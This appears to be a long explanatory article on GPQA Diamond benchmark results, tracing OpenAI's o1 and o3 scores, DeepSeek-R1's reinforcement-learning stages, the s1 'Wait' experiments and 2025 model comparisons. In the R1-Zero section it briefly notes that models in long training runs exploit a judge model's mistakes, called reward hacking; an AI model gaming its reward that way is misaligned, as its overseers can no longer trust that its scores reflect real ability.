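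Majority voting raised GPT-4o's physics score by 9.1 points but its chemistry score by only 2.8, which supports the same conclusion. We would expect this if GPT-4o has the necessary physics knowledge but often makes mistakes in its working that lead to different wrong answers. In chemistry, it more often repeated the same wrong answer.

A test of recall offers another way to separate the two abilities. SimpleQA, which OpenAI also developed, consists of short factual questions with short answers. OpenAI published scores on both tests for two larger models and two small ones.

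| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49.9% | 39.0% |
| o1-preview | 73.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.0% | 7.6% |

In each size class, the reasoning model scores at least 19.8 points higher on Diamond (the gap for the small pair), while its recall is about the same. The clearest case is o1-mini, which OpenAI offered for work that needs reasoning "but not broad world knowledge". It answered only about one in thirteen SimpleQA questions correctly but beat GPT-4o on Diamond by ten points.

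Knowledge also matters. On Diamond, o1-preview scored 13 points higher than o1-mini, a smaller model with far less factual knowledge. But o1-preview may also reason better, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. The pairs are only roughly matched, because OpenAI did not disclose which base models it used for the o1 series.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the questions measure highly specific expertise, since they are meant to be unsolvable for clever generalists. Rein's team did choose the questions that way, but a generalist can fail for lack of knowledge that a large language model already has. In physics, lack of knowledge was apparently not GPT-4o's main obstacle, because a model with nearly the same factual recall avoided most of its errors. The argument is stronger for chemistry.

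Results on other tests showed a similar pattern. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74.4 percent. Scores on MMLU, which models had already nearly saturated, rose only from 88.0 to 90.8 percent. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language-focused tasks.

### Comparison with PhD holders

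OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and announced that o1 was the first model to surpass them. The experts scored just under 70 percent, according to the Nature article. When OpenAI introduced a harder test called FrontierScience, about two years after GPQA came out, it still gave the expert baseline for GPQA as 70 percent.

OpenAI's launch post does not include how many experts took the test, how long they had, or whether they could look things up. OpenAI also did not break down the experts' results by subject. The breakdown matters because o1's 77.3 percent combines a very high physics score with a chemistry score of 64.7 percent. If the chemists among the experts scored about 70 percent, they did better than o1 in their own field.

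Chance also affects scores on so few questions. The lead of about seven points is somewhat less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so it is probably real. The three-point lead of o1-preview could easily be luck. The o1 score was still below the 81.3 percent that other researchers report for the original question checkers, though the rule for choosing Diamond questions raised that figure.

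OpenAI warned against concluding that o1 outperforms PhD holders in general, and claimed only that the model is better at some of the problems they should be able to solve. GPQA Diamond doesn't involve planning experiments, judging literature or working on open questions, and each question includes the right answer among four options.

Scientists who commented for Nature were mostly impressed. David Rein thought o1 was plausibly a fundamental improvement in core reasoning. Mario Krenn, who leads a group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, found o1's answers in quantum physics much more detailed and coherent than GPT-4o's. Physics was also the subject in which o1's Diamond score had risen most.

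Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, which applies AI to molecular biology, told the magazine that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at supporting scientific work since GPT-4. He thought o1 changed that. In the year and a half before o1, the best Diamond score had risen from GPT-4's 35.7 percent to 59.4 percent, but working scientists had noticed little change. White also warned that o1's output still needed close checking, and that a novice would not be able to spot a bad experimental protocol.

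### The o1 that customers received

The September scores for o1 were for a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use yet. The full o1 reached ChatGPT in early December, and on 17 December OpenAI offered developers a newer version that scored 75.7 percent on Diamond, 1.6 points (about three questions) below the September figure.

A gap of this size may be due to chance. The December version did better on AIME, scoring 79.2 percent, up from 74.4. It also used 60 percent fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview on an average request. The September test had used the maximum test-time setting, so the newer version may have missed a few more questions because its chain of thought was shorter.

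Epoch AI's independent test of the December version of o1 supports the score. Its results page, *o1*, lists 77 percent on Diamond, about 20 points more than Epoch measured for the best models from Anthropic and Google that autumn.

Also in December, OpenAI began selling a $200-a-month subscription that included o1 pro mode, which uses more computation on each question. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted in *o1 Turns Pro*, put pro mode's Diamond score at 79 percent, only one or two points above ordinary o1.

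OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* promotes the mode mainly for its reliability, using a stricter measure that counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in four out of four attempts. If $p_i$ is again the model's chance of answering question i correctly, its expected score on this measure is the average of $p_i^4$ over all the questions. A model with a 77 percent chance on every question would have an expected ordinary score of 77 percent, but a four-out-of-four score of only about 35 percent. A model that always gets the same 77 percent of questions right and the rest wrong would score 77 percent on both measures. Extra computation can therefore make a model considerably more reliable while adding little to its ordinary Diamond score.

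### The o3 preview of 20 December

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on the last of twelve days of product announcements. Mark Chen, then its senior vice president of research, showed a bar chart of Diamond scores, as programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Live blog* (2024). The scores were 78.3 percent for o1-preview, 78.0 percent for o1 and 87.7 percent for o3.

The chart's bars for the two older models show the majority-vote figures from September, including the one that was probably a mistake. The chart also shows majority-vote scores for AIME, 56.7 percent for o1-preview and 83.3 percent for o1. OpenAI's single-answer AIME scores were lower, at 44.6 and 74.4 percent.

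o3's bars may also have been majority votes. Its AIME score of 96.7 percent offers some support for this. The 2024 exam had two papers of 15 problems each, and 96.7 percent is 29 correct answers out of 30. One vote on each problem would always give a whole number of correct answers, whereas an average over many single answers would do so only by coincidence. But a single run would also give a whole number, so the score doesn't establish that o3's results were majority votes.

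The Diamond score of 87.7 percent is harder to interpret. It must be some kind of average, because 173 correct answers out of 198 would give 87.4 percent and 174 would give 87.9 percent. The score could still come from voting, because o1's majority-vote score of 78.0 percent does not correspond to a whole number of questions either.

Outsiders could not check the o3 preview's GPQA Diamond score. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked or when customers would get it, and that only a limited number of safety and security researchers would have access at first. Epoch AI later considered whether developers were inflating their Diamond scores by voting among several answers to each question. It found no evidence of this in the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, but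 the o3 preview was not among them.

During the same livestream, OpenAI's staff had the smaller o3-mini write and run a script that tested o3-mini itself on Diamond. The prompt, which Willison copied down, included the public URL of a file with all the questions and correct answers. Anyone training a model on web data would have to take care to exclude that file.

The best information about how much computation the preview could use comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-1, which consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, tried it on o3 before the announcement and described the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On a set of 100 puzzles, o3 solved 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The second figure is easily confused with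 o3's Diamond score.

Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both settings. The higher-compute setting made more attempts of the same length, and took roughly 172 times as much computation to gain the extra 12 points. François Chollet, who created the test, guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought with another model judging them, but called this speculation. OpenAI did not disclose how many samples it used for Diamond.

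### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. It scored 83.3 percent on Diamond without tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini*. That is 4.4 points, or about nine questions, below the preview's score. The difference was much larger on two other tests.

| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% |
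| ARC-AGI-1 | 76% (6 samples), 88% (1,024 samples) | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium effort) |
| FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the o3 preview and the released o3 that OpenAI confirmed to the foundation. The released o3 was a different model, could take images as input, and had further training for chat and other products. It did not offer the amount of test-time compute that the preview had used. The Decoder adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture, but the foundation's list includes neither point. The foundation had earlier written that the "compute tiers" were smaller, which could refer to the computation spent on answers rather than the size of the model.

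OpenAI's staff gave similar explanations. Wenda Zhou, a member of the technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use, according to Dataconomy (2025). Chen had said in December that the score of over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it scored about 10 percent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that Epoch also used a later version of the problem set, with 290 problems instead of 180. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that agreed with Epoch's.

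None of these statements is specifically about Diamond, so the causes of the 4.4-point gap can only be inferred. Voting alone probably explains little of it, because it added less than a point to o1's score, and o3 presumably gave inconsistent answers to even fewer questions, leaving less for a vote to correct. A more elaborate way of choosing among answers could have added more. On AIME, o1 scored 83 percent with a vote among 64 answers and 93 percent when OpenAI used a trained scoring model to choose from 1,000.

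Giving the released model more time might not have closed the gap either. In OpenAI's library of results, o3 scores 78.6 percent at low effort, 82.8 percent at the default setting and 83.4 percent at high effort. Going from default to high effort adds about one correct answer. If further effort kept adding so little, matching the preview's nine extra correct answers would have required a different model or a better way of using many samples.

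The 4.4-point gap could also be partly luck. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the gap is not strong evidence that the preview was better at these questions. The evidence from the other two tests is stronger, but for ARC-AGI, OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles and did not train the released o3 directly on them.

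OpenAI attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more of the same training. In April 2025 it wrote that it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and reasoning at test time about tenfold, and that performance was still rising. Among models available to customers, the Diamond score rose from 75.7 percent for o1 in December 2024 to 83.3 percent for o3 in April 2025. The o3 preview's 87.7 percent was still within the range of the strongest models in August 2025.

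## DeepSeek-R1 and open experiments on reasoning training, January to February 2025

OpenAI had described o1's training only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, that anyone could download, and explained how it had trained the model in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a little below o1-preview. DeepSeek also published a Diamond score for each stage of the training, and these scores show where the gains came from.

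Guo, Yang and colleagues published a version of the paper in *Nature* in September 2025, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. By then other groups had run their own experiments. In one of the simplest, called s1, researchers trained a smaller model on only 1,000 examples.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. Developers normally give such a model supervised fine-tuning next, in which it learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that step in its first experiment, R1-Zero, because it suspected human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

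DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The model wrote 16 replies to each question, and a program gave each reply separate rewards for a correct final answer and for using the tags properly. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It decided against using a second neural network as a judge because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

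This approach needs questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 15,000 in logic and 22,000 in science. The science questions are much like GPQA's. They are multiple-choice, with four to eight options, and 46.5 percent are in chemistry, 30.7 percent in biology and 15.5 percent in physics. Some of the improvement on Diamond may therefore come from practice with similar questions.

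DeepSeek turned the rewards into changes in the model with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each reply with the other replies to the same question. If G replies earn rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the "advantage" of reply i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 replies use the tags properly and four have the right answer. The format reward is the same for every reply, so it cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each right reply an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the four right replies more likely and the other twelve less likely.

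If all 16 replies are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can only strengthen answers that the model already produces some of the time. Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this problem, since 16 blind guesses among four options will almost always include a right one, but a lucky guess then gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

The full objective, which training tries to increase, also limits how far the model moves in one update:

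$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

$\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives reply i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good reply more likely brings no further benefit once the ratio passes 1 + ε. $D_i$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over the run.

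An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually needs a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished reply will earn. That reward is hard to predict when the model may later reverse its earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's replies grew longer even though DeepSeek gave no reward for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times more common. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Accuracy and reply length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum reply length to 65,536 tokens.

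R1-Zero scored 75.8 percent on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but ordinary post-training, scored 59.1 percent, which is 16.7 points lower, or about 33 questions. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, so run-to-run variation should be small. DeepSeek gives no Diamond score for the base model itself, so the total gain from reinforcement learning is unknown.

Older articles may quote lower scores for R1-Zero. ARC Prize, for example, lists an AIME score of 71 percent, which suggests that DeepSeek revised its results after the first version of the paper.

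### What R1's extra stages did

R1-Zero was good at reasoning but awkward to use. Its replies were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, mostly by sampling R1-Zero's replies, keeping correct ones and having DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up. It fine-tuned the base model on these examples, which gave a version called Dev1.
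2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language. The result was Dev2.
3. It used the model from the second stage to generate a much larger set of reasoning examples, again keeping only correct ones. With about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, it trained Dev3.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies, which produced the final R1.

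DeepSeek tested every version. SimpleQA, in the last column, is the test of short factual questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 39.2% | 24.9% |
| R1-Zero | 75.8% | 77.9% | 30.3% |
| R1 Dev1 | 66.1% | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| R1 Dev2 | 70.7% | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| R1 Dev3 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 24.9% |
| R1 | 71.5% | 79.8% | 30.1% |

The finished R1 scored 4.3 points lower on Diamond than R1-Zero, a difference of eight to nine questions. The later training stages were mainly meant to make the model more useful, and they improved its ability to follow instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests this ability, R1-Zero scored 46.6 percent and R1 scored 83.3 percent.

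DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples in the first stage. R1 later recovered the loss on AIME but not on Diamond. One possible reason is that only 10,000 of the roughly 805,000 examples in the third stage were in science, compared with about 395,000 in mathematics.

Imitation contributed more to R1's Diamond score than the emphasis on reinforcement learning might suggest. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, Dev1 scored seven points higher on Diamond than DeepSeek-V3. Dev3 may be an even clearer case. According to DeepSeek's training details, the company went back to the original base model for the third stage, so Dev3 reached 71.2 percent without any reinforcement learning of its own. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says instead that this stage continued from the second-stage model.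 DeepSeek's account is probably more reliable. Either way, the examples came from models that had been through reinforcement learning.

To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but it acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024, which include GPQA, may have leaked. Leaked questions in the base model's training text would probably have helped DeepSeek-V3 as well, so they do not obviously explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

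### Smaller models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last two rows of the table are for comparison.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
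|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.8% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 65.0% | 16.0% |

Even the smallest model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it scored below the original GPT-4 on Diamond. The 7B and 8B models solved five to six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only matched it on Diamond. Above 14 billion parameters, AIME scores barely changed, while Diamond scores kept rising. A small model can apparently learn to reason well about school mathematics, but it has less capacity to store the facts needed for graduate chemistry and physics.

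DeepSeek then tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation for a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. The trained model scored 55.0 percent on Diamond, seven points below the distilled model of the same size. In early trials with a 7B and a 16B model, reinforcement learning had produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their replies grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the strength of the base model.

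### s1: a thousand examples and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get reasoning like o1's. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write a solution to each. They then selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, compared with the few thousand examples used for Dev1, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

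Qwen scored 49.0 percent on Diamond before this training and 56.6 percent after, a gain of 15 questions. An AI grader judged 53.6 percent of the training solutions correct, and the researchers kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

They also developed budget forcing, a way to control how long the finished model reasons. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To extend the reasoning, they remove that marker when the model produces it and add the word "Wait". The model then continues, often by checking its work. In one example, it first counted two r's in "raspberry" and found the third after the added "Wait".

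A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, which was trained on R1's solutions to the same 1,000 questions. Budget forcing had little effect on the two models' Diamond scores.

| Times "Wait" was added | s1 | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 62.6% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 58.6% | not reported |

The gain for each model is at most six questions out of 198. Muennighoff and colleagues give 95 percent confidence intervals for some comparisons between versions of s1, and on Diamond these extend about 7.5 points either way, so a three-point gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found that tiny numerical differences between runs could change the course of a long chain of thought, even with the same random seed.

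The choice of word may not matter either. Adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice also gave 59.6 percent, though removing the end marker twice without adding a word gave 55.1 percent. On AIME, the benefit levelled off after six additions, and with too many the model could get stuck in a loop.

The original pool of training questions for s1 included 348 from GPQA, exactly the number in the 546-question Extended set that are not in Diamond. The selection procedure kept every one of these that Gemini had answered correctly. Muennighoff and colleagues checked for text that overlapped with Diamond, so the test itself was not leaked, but s1 was trained on questions by the same writers.

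One of their comparisons suggests that training on GPQA questions was not essential. They trained another version on the 1,000 examples with the longest reasoning, which probably included few GPQA questions because Gemini's reasoning on those was shorter than average. With thinking length capped for both models, this version scored 59.6 percent on Diamond and s1 scored 57.6 percent.

### How much does longer thinking help?

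The three effort settings on OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, provide a clearer test of thinking time. Muennighoff and colleagues list the model's scores at each setting.

| o3-mini setting | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.6% | 56.3% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 75.8% |
| High | 79.7% | 83.8% |

Going from low to high effort raised the Diamond score by 9.1 points, or 18 questions, and removed almost a third of the errors. On AIME, it removed more than three-fifths of the errors. The first increase in effort helped more than the second on both tests.

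*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) applied similar variations to tasks that depend on factual knowledge. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, o3-mini and several distilled from R1. They changed the effort setting on some, limited thinking tokens on others, and added "Wait" up to 12 times for the rest. They concluded that longer thinking does not yet work for such tasks. Some limits were low, at most 2,048 tokens for Google's models, so the result does not cover very long reasoning on every model.

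GPQA Diamond seems to fall between tests of recall and tests of reasoning. Extra reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score by more than it should have if Diamond mainly measured recall. But the gain was much smaller than on AIME, where the necessary facts are few and well known.

Running a model many times is not a substitute for training it to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues took majority votes among as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model, but it still scored below s1. DeepSeek reports a similar result for GPT-4o on competition mathematics, where voting among 16 answers barely improved the score despite using more tokens than a single answer from R1. The model writes each answer separately, so it can't build on earlier attempts the way it can return to an earlier mistake in a long chain of thought.

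### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what reasoning training changes. One view is that the base model already has the knowledge and most of the skill, and training only gets the model to use them. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for s1. They think the model was trained on large amounts of reasoning text during pretraining, and that their 1,000 examples "activated" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiment, states more firmly that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights".

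I find this view persuasive as far as facts are concerned.

The s1 training set was tiny, and nearly half of its solutions were wrong, so it probably didn't teach the model much science. R1's reinforcement learning also provided little factual information. The right answer to a question with eight options holds at most three bits, so the answers to all 22,000 science questions total no more than about eight kilobytes.

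The SimpleQA scores for R1's stages also support this. Dev1 answered 17.8 percent of these factual questions correctly, and Dev2 answered 28.2 percent. The training between them consisted of mathematics, code, science and logic questions, which would not have taught the model thousands of unrelated facts. More likely, Dev2 was better at retrieving facts it had already learned, or it attempted an answer more often.

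A comparison of models with 32 billion parameters suggests that any knowledge added by distillation made little difference to Diamond scores. Distillation is the form of reasoning training most likely to add knowledge, because the model is trained on full solutions, including the facts they depend on.

| Reasoning training | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 55.0% |
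| 1,000 solutions from Gemini (s1) | 56.6% |
| 1,000 solutions from R1 (s1.1) | 60.6% |
| 800,000 solutions and other examples from DeepSeek | 62.1% |

DeepSeek's distilled model was trained on 800 times as many examples as s1.1 but got only about three more questions right. The comparison is imperfect because s1 and s1.1 started from a version of Qwen that had already been through ordinary post-training, and they were also trained on GPQA questions. Still, if the solutions were teaching the models science they lacked, 800,000 of them should have helped far more than 1,000.

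The case that training adds something new is stronger for skills than for facts. The original Qwen model did not match s1 even with voting, so s1's training added something that repeated sampling could not. DeepSeek writes that base models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning", but also that reinforcement learning lets a model find strategies that human examples would not have shown it. Its base model's training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of those strategies may not have been new to the model.

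Researchers could test this by giving the base model many attempts at each question. If it never finds the answer but the trained model does, training has probably added an ability. This could work on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but not on Diamond, where the model would soon guess the right option. Researchers there would have to read the reasoning and judge whether it was sound.

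The dispute also bears on the objection that GPQA tests specialised knowledge rather than reasoning. R1-Zero is good evidence against the strong form of this objection, because it got 33 more questions right than a model with the same base, and most of the difference probably came from reasoning. The distilled models support a weaker form. Those that reasoned well about mathematics but were too small to hold much science did no better than GPT-4o, so what a model learned from its original training text seems to limit how far better reasoning can raise its score.

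DeepSeek expects that web access would substantially improve R1's GPQA score, which would make sense if many of its remaining errors come from missing facts. Web search had barely helped GPT-4, but a model that can break a problem into steps may be better at working out what to look up.

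## From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, February to August 2025

DeepSeek published its methods, but most of the high scores in 2025 came from closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. The best score for one answer per question rose from 79.7 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini at the end of January to 87.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4 in July. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.7 percent, and GPT-5 pro, a more expensive version, scored 88.4 percent.

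These scores are hard to compare because some headline figures are for a single attempt at each question, while others combine dozens or hundreds of attempts. Google DeepMind put the two kinds in separate rows in its June 2025 comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with rival models, and the table below also separates them. The last column compares each single-attempt score with the best earlier one from a released model, starting from o1's 75.7 percent. It leaves out the o3 preview, which scored 87.7 percent in December 2024 but was never released.

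| Released in 2025 | Model | One attempt | Many attempts combined | One attempt, compared with previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | o3-mini, high effort | 79.7% | | +4.0 |
| 19 February | Grok 3 (Think) | 80.2% | 84.6% | +0.5 |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 84.8% | −2.0 |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | | −8.8 |
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | | +3.8 |
| 16 April | o3 | 83.3% | | −0.7 |
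| 16 April | o4-mini | 81.4% | | −2.6 |
| May | Claude Opus 4 | 79.6% | 83.3% | −4.4 |
| June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, upgraded | 86.4% | | +2.4 |
| July | Grok 4 | 87.5% | | +1.1 |
| 7 August | GPT-5, high effort | 85.7% | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) | −1.8 |

### o3-mini and Grok 3

Even at low effort, o3-mini scored 70.6 percent, more than ten points above o1-mini, the small model it replaced. At high effort it scored 79.7 percent, answering eight more questions correctly than the released o1, although OpenAI (2025) claimed only in its launch post that the two were comparable on these questions.

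The text description of the Diamond chart in the same post gives 77.0 percent for high effort, but OpenAI used 79.7 percent in later comparisons. The medium-effort score was 76.8 percent, so the description probably mislabels the medium-effort score as high effort.

Google DeepMind lists a single-attempt score of 80.2 percent for Grok 3 (Think), the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3, which puts it one question ahead of o3-mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a higher score of 84.6 percent, 4.9 points above o3-mini, but Google DeepMind lists that figure as a majority vote over 64 answers. xAI labels the mathematics score in the preceding sentence cons@64, meaning a 64-answer majority vote, but does not repeat the label for GPQA.

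OpenAI employees complained publicly about this kind of comparison, though their example was the 2025 AIME mathematics exam. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) recounts that xAI's graph showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini but left out o3-mini's majority-vote score. A commentator quoted in *Go Grok Yourself* complained that xAI had also left o3 off the chart in its launch livestream. On Diamond, the o3 preview scored three points higher than Grok 3 did with majority voting.

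Extra computation nearly closed the gap between Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini. With reasoning off, Grok 3 mini scored 66.2 percent and Grok 3 scored 75.4, a difference of about nine points. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, their reasoning versions scored about 84 and 85 percent respectively when xAI gave them a large, unspecified amount of computation.

### How Claude 3.7 Sonnet got three different scores

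Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five days after Grok 3. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes it as an ordinary language model and a reasoning model in one. Users can turn on "extended thinking", a long chain of thought before the answer, and developers can cap its length at any number of tokens up to 128,000.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2 percent on Diamond with extended thinking, according to Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*. That was slightly below the single-attempt scores of o3-mini and Grok 3. Anthropic also reported a score of 84.8 percent, which would have put the model just ahead of Grok 3's majority-vote score.

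Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes the experiment that produced the higher score. A model can use more computation serially, by writing one longer chain of thought, or in parallel, by writing many separate ones. Anthropic combined the two, using computation equivalent to 256 separate replies to each question, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking in each. A second model then chose among the replies without seeing the answer key.

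Anthropic compared two ways of choosing. One was a majority vote. The other was a learned scoring model $s$, which rates each whole reply $y_j$ to a question $x$. If reply $j$ gives the letter $a_j$, the final answer is the letter from the highest-rated reply:

$$\hat a_{\text{score}}=a_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\ s(x,y_j)$$

If a model answers a question with the right letter 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong letter 40 percent of the time, a vote among 64 attempts raises its chance of success from 60 percent to about 95 percent. If the percentages are reversed, voting lowers the chance from 40 percent to about 5 percent. As the number of votes grows, the total score approaches the share of questions on which the right letter is the model's most frequent answer.

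A scoring model can get past that limit. In the second case, about 102 of 256 replies would have the right letter, and a scoring model that rates sound work highly could select one of them. One that couldn't tell good work from bad would select a right reply 40 percent of the time, the same as a single attempt. More replies also make it more likely that a convincing wrong answer gets the top score. Anthropic's scoring model must have been fairly good, because its results kept improving after those from majority voting had levelled off.

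The 84.8 percent score corresponds to 168 correct answers, about 13 more than with one attempt. Anthropic also reports a physics score of 96.5 percent, or 83 of the 86 questions. That leaves 3 errors in physics and 27 in chemistry and biology. o1 had also made most of its errors outside physics, so the imbalance remained despite longer reasoning and 256 attempts.

The method was expensive. At Anthropic's price of $15 per million output tokens, a reply using the full thinking budget would cost a customer about 96 cents, so one such reply to each of the 198 questions would cost about $190. With 256 replies per question, the test would cost almost $49,000, not counting the scoring model. The actual cost was probably well below that, since Anthropic notes that Claude generally stops before reaching its budget.

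Anthropic said the released model did not offer parallel sampling, so 78.2 percent is the better guide to the performance customers could buy.

### Why headline scores mixed the two

Companies had no agreed rule about whether to publish single-attempt or majority-vote scores. One that reported only single-attempt scores would look worse beside a competitor that reported majority votes, so each had a reason to include its highest score. OpenAI's o3-mini charts showed majority-vote results as shaded areas, but a reader who copied only the number at the top of a bar would lose that distinction.

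The newsletter article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 84.8 percent, Grok 3 at 84.6 and o3-mini at 79.7. It correctly gives the setting for each score, but the list still makes o3-mini look five points worse than the others. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 80.2 percent, o3-mini 79.7 and Claude 78.2. That spread is four questions, which is too small to rank the models.

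The size of the boost also varied. Voting among 64 answers added 4.4 points to Grok 3's score but less than one point to o1's. Anthropic's scoring method added 6.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 points for Claude Opus 4. No standard correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and models without long reasoning

On 27 February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which does not write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model yet and a step forward in scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

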